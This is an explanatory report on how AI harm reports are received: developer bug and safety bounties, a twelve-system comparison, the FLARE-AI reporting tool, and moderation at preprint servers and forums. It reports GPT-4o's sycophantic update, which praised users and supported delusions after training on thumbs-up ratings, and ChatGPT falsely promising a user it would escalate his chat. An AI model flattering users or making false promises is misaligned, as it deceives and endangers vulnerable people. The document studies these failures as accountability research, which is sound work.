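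Staff may close a report because they think the claim is false, but also because they have already received the same report, can't reproduce the behaviour or consider it intended. A finder who gets a one-line reply often can't tell which reason applied, and so doesn't know whether better evidence would help.

### Which harms each channel accepts

In a security bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A flaw that let one user read another's conversations would clearly qualify. According to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. Tessa's diet advice involved no attacker, so a programme like this would probably have turned Maxwell away even if its staff had believed her. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts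 only three in its bounty, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI*, and it sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels.

A model-safety bounty pays people who find ways around a model's safeguards, such as a prompt that gets weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot trained to refuse. Anthropic announced an expansion of its programme in 2024. These bounties cover more than security, but they still focus mainly on people trying to misuse a model. They typically leave out harm to people who use the model as intended, and harm that consists of slightly worse results for one group.

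In-app feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, is open to every user and takes seconds. It suits a single bad answer but has no room for a comparison across many outputs, like Sweeney's searches for names. It is also no use to people who are subject to a system without using it. Customer support handles accounts, payments and faults, and its agents usually have no say in how a model behaves. Some users ask the chatbot itself to pass on a complaint, but this can fail. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely promised a user named Allan Brooks that it would escalate his conversation to OpenAI.

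A claim that a system discriminates can therefore fall outside all four channels, even though discrimination is one of the problems outside auditors look for most often.

### Triage and reproduction

Developers told Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors that to fix a problem, they need to know which model and version the person reporting it used, how they accessed it and where they were, since laws differ between countries. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several families and versions, and optional modes such as extended thinking. People use it on Anthropic's website, through the API or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Each route may add its own instructions and filters, so an engineer who tests a different combination may not see the problem and close a true report. An engineer who tested Grok only on X, for instance, would have missed what its separate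 app could still do. But most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

Chatbots are also harder to test than ordinary software because the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations about a certain medicine. An engineer who tries the reported question 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance. If the company closed the report after 20 good answers, it would be dismissing a real problem that would produce about 5,000 failures in a million such conversations.

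If staff try a reported prompt 20 times and get 20 good answers, they can't tell whether the failure is rare or the screenshot was faked. The company can often find out by looking up the conversation in its own records, if the reporter identifies it and agrees to let staff read it. An anonymous reporter may be unwilling to do either.

Duplicate reports also take up time. Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a weakness, because one good report is enough to fix it. But the fiftieth report of a harm is still useful, because it is evidence that the failure isn't confined to one person's conversation. A company that discards duplicates, as a security team might, loses some of its evidence about how common the harm is.

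### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting problems with AI. Four belong to AI developers and three to bodies that coordinate responses to security problems (CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE). Four are public collections of AI failures, and the last is Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty that covers any company's models.

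Reporting systems use different terms for what they accept. The broadest is *flaw*, which means a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a safety, security or other policy to be violated, whether or not harm has followed. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Security professionals call a condition that may lead to an incident a *vulnerability*, and safety engineers call it a *hazard*.

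| System | Accepts | Total fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
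| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 (6) | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 10 (9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All of these | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |
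| AIAAIC | All of these | 10 (9) | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | All of these | 29 (7) | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. A longer form can speed up triage, but it probably also discourages people from reporting.

Of the four company forms, only OpenAI's content form accepts safety incidents, but it is also the only one with no provision for coordination or public disclosure. Someone who reports a security vulnerability to OpenAI through Bugcrowd therefore gets better terms than someone who reports through the content form that ChatGPT hurt them.

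Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so a researcher who finds one has to fill in a separate form for each company. If the researcher stops after the first, the other companies aren't told.

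Recipients also said they need to know whether a reporter has gone public or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this. Sexual images of children raise a different problem, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance on this, although Google directs researchers to its separate process for illegal content.

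Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and three from bounty platforms. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted detail. Many of the AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The list of experts has no category for ordinary users, who are probably even less likely to know about them. The comparison covers only the design of the systems, not how often reports lead to fixes.

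### FLARE-AI and the proposal behind it

FLARE-AI is also the name of a reporting tool that the team built. It grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors from software security, law, social science and other fields, which called for common rules for reporting AI flaws. In their summary, Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers either don't report what they find or tell only one of the companies affected. Many companies offer only an email address, so reporters can't stay anonymous or follow what happens to their report.

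The paper proposed a standard flaw report, which would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the report should also include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. An engineer who reads "3 failures in 600 tries" will know that getting 20 good answers doesn't disprove the report. The paper also asked companies to extend their bounties beyond security and to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. It also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected company and set a delay before the report became public.

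FLARE-AI does part of that centre's work. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops and the reporter sees guidance on which authorities to contact. The other answers determine which further questions appear, so a reporter with little time can fill in six fields and a thorough one up to 30.

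The tool then produces a report in a standard format that software can sort and forward. If the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests the model's developer and the relevant security bodies and databases as recipients. The reporter can choose from dozens of recipients and send the report to all the chosen ones at once, or download it and send it by hand. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports.

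There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had previously found, and their comments led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or leads to more fixes. It could slow triage, because ten recipients who each investigate the same submission do ten times the work of one, and an easier form may attract more weak reports. Sharing triage results would avoid much of the repetition, but companies would have to agree to tell competitors about their flaws.

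### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, public complaints helped get a model withdrawn within days. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported even delusions and destructive plans. AI experts and former executives joined the criticism, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists looking to cover the problem had contacted him.

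OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. Staff spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear to them that the model wasn't behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

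Before the launch, some expert testers who had tried the new model by hand told OpenAI that it "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. Its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and it went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

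The testers' unease, like much of the evidence that outsiders send in, came from experienced people who had noticed something in a few conversations and couldn't quantify it. OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements, none of which measured the problem. A company that treats outside reports the same way will dismiss true ones whenever it has plenty of reassuring data about something else.

The feedback button, the easiest reporting channel for ordinary users, probably also contributed to the harm. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A thumbs-up for an answer that praised a user's delusion would therefore count as a success. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because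 users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

It is unclear how much the complaints contributed to the rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this", but staff were also watching their own data. Conditions were unusually favourable for the complaints, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, anyone could reproduce the flattery in a minute, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

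Less obvious signs of trouble had appeared by March 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then getting emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before. These emails would have looked like praise. The newspaper later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. The company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

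### Reading flagged conversations

A company can also look for harm without waiting for reports, by having people read conversations that its software has flagged. In a statement on community safety, OpenAI says it escalates a "limited subset" of cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm to staff, who investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

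In late 2026, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny team that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. According to Pulse's *Inside ChatGPT's Dark Data*, OpenAI estimated that more than a million users a week showed suicidal intent and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a reviewer needed five minutes per person, checking on a million people would take about 83,000 hours a week, the work of more than 2,000 full-time staff. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, and even a correct flag is of little use to someone in danger if a reviewer reads it days later.

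OpenAI does pay people to read users' prompts on a large scale, but to improve its models. Cox (2026) showed this in September 2026 using leaked documents, in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, and Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, put the number of contractors in the hundreds. The size of OpenAI's safety team therefore partly reflects its priorities, although rating an answer takes less training than judging whether someone is about to kill themselves.

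Privacy is also a constraint. Cox found that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. A larger safety team would have to read more private material, much of it from people in distress who thought nobody was watching. Privacy may also prevent a company from discussing a harmed person's conversations with an outsider who reports the harm.

### Missing figures

The large AI developers do not appear to publish how many reports of harm they receive, what share they accept, how long they take to reply or how often a report leads to a change. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that rejects nearly all its reports is careless or receives mostly bad ones.

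Evidence about rejected reports comes mainly from the press. According to the AI-generated summary published with The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, and the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on reported problems. Such a summary is weak evidence for the details, but if it is right, companies can wrongly dismiss even security reports, which have the most developed reporting channels.

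A company could estimate fairly cheaply how often it wrongly dismisses reports. It could pay outside experts to re-examine a random sample of 300 closed reports. If 15 turned out to be true, the rate of false dismissal among closed reports would be about 5%, give or take roughly 2.5 percentage points. The company could publish the result without reporters' names or private conversations.

Companies may not do this voluntarily. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later evaluations, most of them by third parties. The developers' own reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias was declining. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped win customers or a rule required them.

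## Preprint servers

A finder who hears nothing back from a company can publish the evidence. Peer review often takes months, so many researchers post their papers on a preprint server first. The largest, arXiv, opened in 1991 and carries papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Much AI research appears there before anywhere else. An audit posted on arXiv appears alongside papers by the AI companies' own researchers, which makes it look more respectable than a blog post.

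### What an arXiv listing is worth

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They check that a paper is complete, carefully prepared and in the right subject category, and that it would interest researchers in that field. They can decline work that lacks originality or significance, or that seems to contain plagiarism or falsified data. But they don't rerun experiments or send the paper to referees, and arXiv states openly that moderation is not peer review.

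Many readers treat a listing on a preprint server as a mark of quality. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv is arguably taking over the role of journals and conferences in computer science, so a paper there can be "a status-conferring accomplishment" in itself. Readers used to have some reason for this, because writing a paper in proper academic form took skill and weeks of work, and most people who did it were researchers. Singh (2025) argues that language models have made polish a weaker sign of substance.

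Readers of SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, have made the same mistake. Fact-checkers debunked one of its papers, and SocArXiv's team thought the paper unreliable, but by then people had downloaded it almost 10,000 times. The team explained in response that its moderators don't evaluate the research they let through.

A refusal is also weak evidence against a finding. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically turns away news items, opinion pieces, information about political causes, undergraduate research and very short work. Maxwell's screenshots of Tessa were accurate but would have been too short for arXiv.

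### One audit's route through arXiv

Suppose a retired pharmacist asks a chatbot 600 questions about combining medicines, and 12 of the answers (2%) are dangerous. The pharmacist has never published a paper and wants to post one about these results on arXiv.

After opening an account, the pharmacist needs an *endorsement*, in which an established arXiv author in the field vouches for them. arXiv recommends asking someone the newcomer knows personally, such as a thesis adviser. A newcomer without such contacts can look up related arXiv papers, click a link that shows which of their authors may endorse, and email one of them a draft with a six-character code. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once. The endorser only has to check that the paper suits the field and that the newcomer knows the basics, not read it closely or confirm its results. An endorser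 with doubts can ignore the request or record a vote against the newcomer, which arXiv keeps private.

Endorsers gain nothing by endorsing a stranger, and arXiv can take away their right to endorse, so it is safer to ignore the request. Some do consider requests from strangers. Monperrus, for example, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI reviewer before deciding.

Until January 2026, a newcomer with a university email address could skip this step. Jones (2026) reports in *Science* that first-time authors at universities have also needed an endorsement since 21 January. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. The formal requirement hasn't changed for the pharmacist, who never had a university address, but endorsers probably now get more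 requests from strangers. People outside universities may also not qualify for the exceptions. In mathematics, arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page offers automatic endorsement to people who have already co-authored a paper on the site, but only if they have an institutional email address.

Once endorsed, the pharmacist chooses a category, probably Computers and Society, and submits the paper. A moderator may move it to a different category. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers, and that a quality-assurance tool or a moderator can put a submission on hold for closer review. arXiv often rejects the held papers. A paper that audits a chatbot has to quote it, so software that looks for machine-written text might flag the pharmacist's evidence. It would be sensible to put the transcripts in a clearly labelled appendix.

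If arXiv declines the paper, the pharmacist gets no feedback on it. The pharmacist can appeal, but arXiv sometimes won't consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper, which defeats the purpose of posting a preprint. The senior moderators who chair each section check whether their colleagues followed the procedure but seldom overrule them on content. The appeal decision is final and also comes without feedback, so an author whose only mistake was a badly worded abstract may never find out.

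### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its practice for computer science survey articles, which review earlier research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Both must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before being submitted to arXiv (arXiv, *Attention Authors*, 2025). The news site 404 Media reported that arXiv complained of surveys that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". In a longer excerpt quoted by HKUST Library, arXiv also blamed language models for making papers without new results fast and easy to write.

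The pharmacist's audit contains new results, so this rule doesn't apply to it. But if the pharmacist used the same 12 answers as examples in an essay arguing that chatbots should refuse questions about combining medicines, arXiv would probably class the essay as a position paper and ask for proof of peer review. It would also ask for proof if the pharmacist collected other people's reports of dangerous advice into a survey. The harm is equally real in each case, so a refusal under this rule isn't evidence for or against the finding.

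Many papers fall near the line because audits often end with recommendations. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) write in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that arXiv bases its initial decision on titles and abstracts. If that is right, the pharmacist should put the 600 questions and the 2% in the abstract and leave the recommendations for the end.

Elazar and Antoniak also tested arXiv's reasons for the rule, because the announcement had included no figures. They used an existing language model to separate surveys and position papers from other computer science papers by title and abstract, and checked its answers against labels they had made by hand. Then they estimated how many papers in each group a language model had written. One of their two methods relies on how often certain adjectives appear. It wrongly attributed to language models 13.1% of the surveys and position papers from 2020 to 2022,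 before ChatGPT existed, so they corrected for this error.

After the correction, an estimated 21.4% of surveys and position papers from 2023 to 2025 were machine-written, compared with 14.0% of other papers. arXiv was therefore right that the problem was more common in the papers it restricted. But those papers are a minority, and by the study's estimates, rejecting every machine-written one would have removed only about one in seven of the machine-written papers in computer science.

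The rule also affects some fields much more than others. The model classed 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as surveys or position papers, compared with 2.4% in Computer Vision. Many harm reports belong in Computers and Society, so the rule is unusually likely to affect them. That category also had the highest estimated share of machine-written papers among the ten studied, 20.2%, which gave arXiv a reason to be strict there. The share of papers kept off arXiv will be smaller than 49.2% because authors can still post papers that have passed peer review, and arXiv's moderators may classify papers differently from the model.

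### Fabricated references and one-year bans

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. 404 Media reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" for a ban, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich said banned authors would afterwards need to get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before submitting it. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that arXiv imposes this requirement only in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically drops it after three accepted papers.

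Dietterich argues that if authors did not check a language model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." This is reasonable when readers cannot check the results themselves, but it is weaker for the pharmacist's audit, because anyone can put the same questions to the chatbot. If the pharmacist had used a language model to write the background section and missed one invented reference, arXiv could reject a true finding and ban its author for a year. An author working alone probably runs a greater risk of this than one whose colleagues read the draft, though checking that every reference exists takes only an afternoon.

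The ban does little against more careful fraud. Someone who invented all 600 answers but cited real papers would leave none of the evidence that arXiv looks for. arXiv would probably post the paper unless a moderator became suspicious, and readers might accept a false finding because it was on arXiv.

Invented references are common enough to justify some response. A study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 of them in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson told Times Higher Education that the study's estimates implied thousands of papers with invented references would appear on arXiv every year. arXiv would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If it punished only a few authors, he said, the rest would have little reason to check their references.

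### SocArXiv's policy on AI

SocArXiv went further in November 2025. Cohen, the sociologist who directs it, writes that it stopped taking papers about AI models, including papers that tested them. The pause lasted about three months, with exceptions for some empirical social science about AI in society. During that period, SocArXiv could easily have turned away the pharmacist's audit because of its topic alone.

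The *AI Policy* (2026) that replaced the pause on 8 March lists independent researchers among the people it is meant to serve, because they may need clearer signals about why a paper falls short. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* (2025) promises a reason with every rejection, and authors can fix the problem and resubmit. SocArXiv requires no endorsement, but the submitting author needs a public profile on ORCID, a free registry of researchers, under the name on the paper. SocArXiv doesn't allow pseudonyms, which rules it out for someone who fears retaliation from an employer or doesn't want to be publicly known as a victim.

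Authors may use AI to translate, edit or help analyse data if they disclose it, but they may not paste in text that a model wrote. Three of the policy's other prohibitions could cause trouble for a legitimate audit:

- SocArXiv bars technical assessments of AI systems that a language model performs. It also allows "machine-assisted content or data analysis". An audit that used a model to sort thousands of answers, as CCDH used AI to help classify Grok's images, could fall under either rule.
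- It bars "dialogue" with a language model as if the model were human. Auditors have to converse with a chatbot to test it, so they should make clear that the transcript is a test record and not an interview.
- It bars made-up data on human subjects, including simulated samples. Auditors often use a *simulated account*, which they set up to stand in for a kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. The child is invented but the chatbot's answers are real, and a hurried moderator might miss the difference.

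SocArXiv accepts essays and critiques, so it could take a position paper that arXiv would turn away until it had passed peer review. Judging by the written rules, the servers would probably treat different reports of the same harm as follows.

| Report | arXiv, computer science | SocArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot and a few lines of comment | Refusal as very short work | Refusal as uninformative or incomplete |
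| An audit with 600 test questions | Eligible with an endorsement | Eligible if it contributes to social science |
| A position paper on the harm | Peer review required first | Eligible if original |
| A survey of earlier reports | Peer review required first | Eligible if it adds something to them |
| An audit with invented references | One-year ban | Permanent ban for fraud |
| An audit with invented answers from the chatbot | Acceptance, unless someone notices | Acceptance, unless someone notices |

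### Zenodo, SSRN and personal sites

arXiv's advice to people who can't get an endorsement is to post on their own website or submit to a journal. They can also use Zenodo, a general repository that gives each upload a permanent identifier, which makes the work easy to cite. Because almost anyone can upload almost anything there, a Zenodo link is evidence that a document exists and when its author posted it, and of little else. SSRN, which belongs to the publisher Elsevier and is best known for social science and law, has a stronger academic reputation. It requires authors to disclose substantial AI help, according to *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?*, but disclosure doesn't make a result more likely to be right.

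Readers of a personal site can judge a finding only by the author's reputation and the evidence itself. That could be enough for the pharmacist's audit if the page included every question and answer, the dates and the model version. Such a page would be better evidence than an arXiv paper that reported only the 2%. But a reporter or engineer deciding what to read first may never open the page.

### Volume, volunteers and authors without contacts

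The case for stricter filters rests mainly on volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. That is about 22 tickets per 100 submissions, compared with about 14 in 2023. If arXiv still had the 205 moderators it had in 2023, each would have had to handle nearly 200 papers that month, or about 16 hours of unpaid work at five minutes a paper.

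arXiv responded on 1 October by limiting each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. In a statement that Gault (2026) quotes, Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The limit did not reduce the total at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's figure at 42,152, a new record, though one month is too short a time to judge the policy.

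arXiv's limit of two submissions a month hardly matters to someone with a single audit, and it will help them if it shortens the queue. Avasthi (2026) opposes the limit and points out that rejected papers count towards it, so a moderator's mistake uses up half of the author's monthly allowance. The limit also applies only to the submitter, so a business that sells fake papers can rotate its submitters. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to speed up papers that come with their data, code and a record of how AI was used. This would suit outside auditors, who often have good logs and no credentials. However, a language model can produce 600 convincing chatbot transcripts in minutes, so these logs would need a spot check against the real system.

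Endorsement is harder to defend for this group. It reduces the number of junk papers moderators have to read, and nobody has shown that a simpler filter would work as well. But whether a newcomer gets an endorsement depends partly on whom they know, which has no bearing on whether their findings about a chatbot are correct. *Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher posted on Zenodo, describes asking arXiv for a provisional route for people without an endorser. By the researcher's account, arXiv answered that "we cannot make exceptions", even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. This account, from one side of a single dispute, suggests that arXiv applies the rule rigidly, but it can't show how many sound papers the rule keeps out.

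arXiv's independence is unlikely to change much for these authors. On 1 July 2026, as its *latest news* page records, arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became a separate non-profit. Information Today's *After decades of productive partnership with Cornell University* gives closer work with governments and scientific societies and wider fundraising as expected benefits, and says that the mission will stay the same. The Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are paying to modernise arXiv's technology, which might eventually shorten holds.

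Before SocArXiv settled its policy, Cohen considered a more permissive approach. He wrote that bad papers on the server don't hurt the good ones, and that accepting a bad paper may be more practical when rejecting it takes more work. This approach works only if readers don't take a listing as a sign of quality, and Cohen reminds people that SocArXiv is not a collection of the best research. It would be harder for arXiv, whose listings already confer status.

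Figures on rejections are scarce. engrXiv (2025), a server for engineering, says it declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 because so many were plausible-sounding machine-written papers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's rejection rate had climbed and that holds had risen even faster, but the article gives no numbers. SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before. It says its rejection rate is much higher than it used to be, but it doesn't have the data on total submissions needed to calculate the rate.

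None of these servers appears to publish outcomes by affiliation. The closest evidence is a remark by Cohen and his colleagues, given without figures, that a "disproportionate share" of spam and AI-generated submissions comes from independent scholars. This doesn't mean that most independent scholars submit such papers. If servers do reject unaffiliated authors more often, the cause could be prejudice, weaker papers or both. arXiv could find out by giving moderators the same papers with randomly changed affiliations, or by having experts reread a sample of its rejections, as a company could with closed reports.

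## Forum moderation

An online forum can put a finding in front of knowledgeable readers within a day, without an endorser or peer review. Forums differ in who decides what those readers see. On Hacker News, a technology site, readers' votes largely decide which posts reach the front page. Two other forums check newcomers first: LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI where many AI safety researchers post, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good).

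### First posts and the public list of rejections

LessWrong's team reviews every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The team used to let many weak posts through and leave readers to vote them down, which wasted readers' time and left bad posts in search results. Blocking those posts avoided these problems, but nobody outside the team could see when it had made a mistake. In spring 2023 the team announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that it would block more first posts but publish the rejected ones on an open page, usually with a reason. It invited people to look there for good posts it had wrongly rejected. An author who disagrees with a rejection can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it.

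The standard reasons for rejection include muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction, ignoring earlier discussion and making only basic points about AI. A post can have any of these faults and still make a true claim. The pharmacist with 600 test questions would have a fair chance of acceptance if the opening paragraph gave the 2% result. Maxwell's screenshots of Tessa might have failed because they didn't build on earlier LessWrong discussions.

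LessWrong's rejections are public, unlike arXiv's refusals or AI companies' closed reports, so anyone can recheck a sample. Nobody appears to have done this systematically.

Readers vote on published posts, and a post's total score, called karma, affects how many other people see it. Votes are a weak test of technical claims, and polished writing can attract them. In the comments on LessWrong's first AI policy, one user described a post they thought was vapid and obviously written by ChatGPT, which spent several hours on Hacker News's front page with 70 upvotes. Another user pointed out that, in the same discussion, a comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes while one written without it had 1.

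### Vouching for every sentence

LessWrong adopted its policy on writing with large language models (LLMs), *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, in March 2025. Authors could use AI to help them write, but they had to add significant value, "vouch for everything in the result", and spend at least a minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A later, undated note bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

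The policy made an exception that suits reports of harm, such as an audit of a chatbot. A post could quote AI output of any quality if the author labelled it with details such as the model and the prompt, the output was the subject of analysis, and the rest of the post was substantial. But the later note limits the policy's guidance to established users. Read literally, it would stop a newcomer from quoting the dangerous answers their post was about. Moderators probably don't intend this, but a careful newcomer might leave out the evidence to be safe.

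*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* set out the current rules in early 2026. The team admitted that forbidding an AI style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a block marked with the model's name. They don't have to mark light AI editing, or research they did with AI and wrote up in their own words. A detector scores the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high, including those by established users. The team also lowered the score that triggers a rejection. A newcomer may use the blocks, but a first post that consists mostly of them will probably be rejected. The pharmacist should therefore put the chatbot's 12 dangerous answers in blocks and write everything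 else unaided.

The team based these rules partly on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay arguing that readers care mainly about the thinking behind words, and that AI text has no such thinking behind it. The policy depends only on the weaker claim that the person named as the author did not produce the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author may have to admit that a model wrote it and that they aren't confident at all. AI editing can have the same effect when it adds qualifiers or swaps words without the author noticing.

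This argument is strongest for findings that depend on a witness. If someone writes that they stopped taking their medicine on a chatbot's advice, readers need to know that this person stands by each detail. The argument is weaker for the pharmacist's audit, as is Dietterich's argument about unchecked AI output, because readers can check the audit themselves.

### Objections from users

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, writes many posts by dictating a draft, having Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose, and editing the result. Several of Nanda's widely read posts seemed to need the AI label under the 2026 update. Nanda expected readers to take the label as a sign of worthless text, and suggested letting authors choose from a range of labels. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, replied that lightly edited dictation was fine, and a moderator reported that the posts had scored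 0.0 on the detector.

The moderators rejected the range of labels. Authors on LessWrong often report their own reactions, such as surprise at a result, and a reader who knows only that a post is "50% AI written" can't tell which reactions are real. Nanda then proposed that authors declare that they stood by the text as if they had written it. The reply was, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call." The moderators found that users with high karma also misjudged their own AI-assisted writing, though less often than newcomers did.

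Another user's experience supports them. While drafting a long series by dictating to Claude, this user said the drafts were no worse than their normal writing. They later reread the drafts, found them almost useless, and started rewriting everything by hand, although they blamed their own thin dictation more than Claude.

Other users thought the rules targeted the wrong thing, because an author can copy a model's mistakes in their own words. One pointed to a post about solar storms that LessWrong's moderators had curated, or selected for promotion. Its author had used AI in the research. Jeffrey Heninger, another user, showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably had more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought its main claim was sound. If Heninger is right, the moderators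 wrongly accepted the post, and a detector of AI prose could not have prevented that.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum also hid new users' posts until a moderator had reviewed the user, according to *Forum update* (2020). It is more lenient than LessWrong about AI text. Its moderators decided against a ban because AI helps some authors express their ideas. They also decided against relying on votes alone, because readers were losing time on posts that looked substantial but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas.

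At first the forum asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notices. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming they had edited it heavily. Readers also disliked having to read a notice before the post itself.

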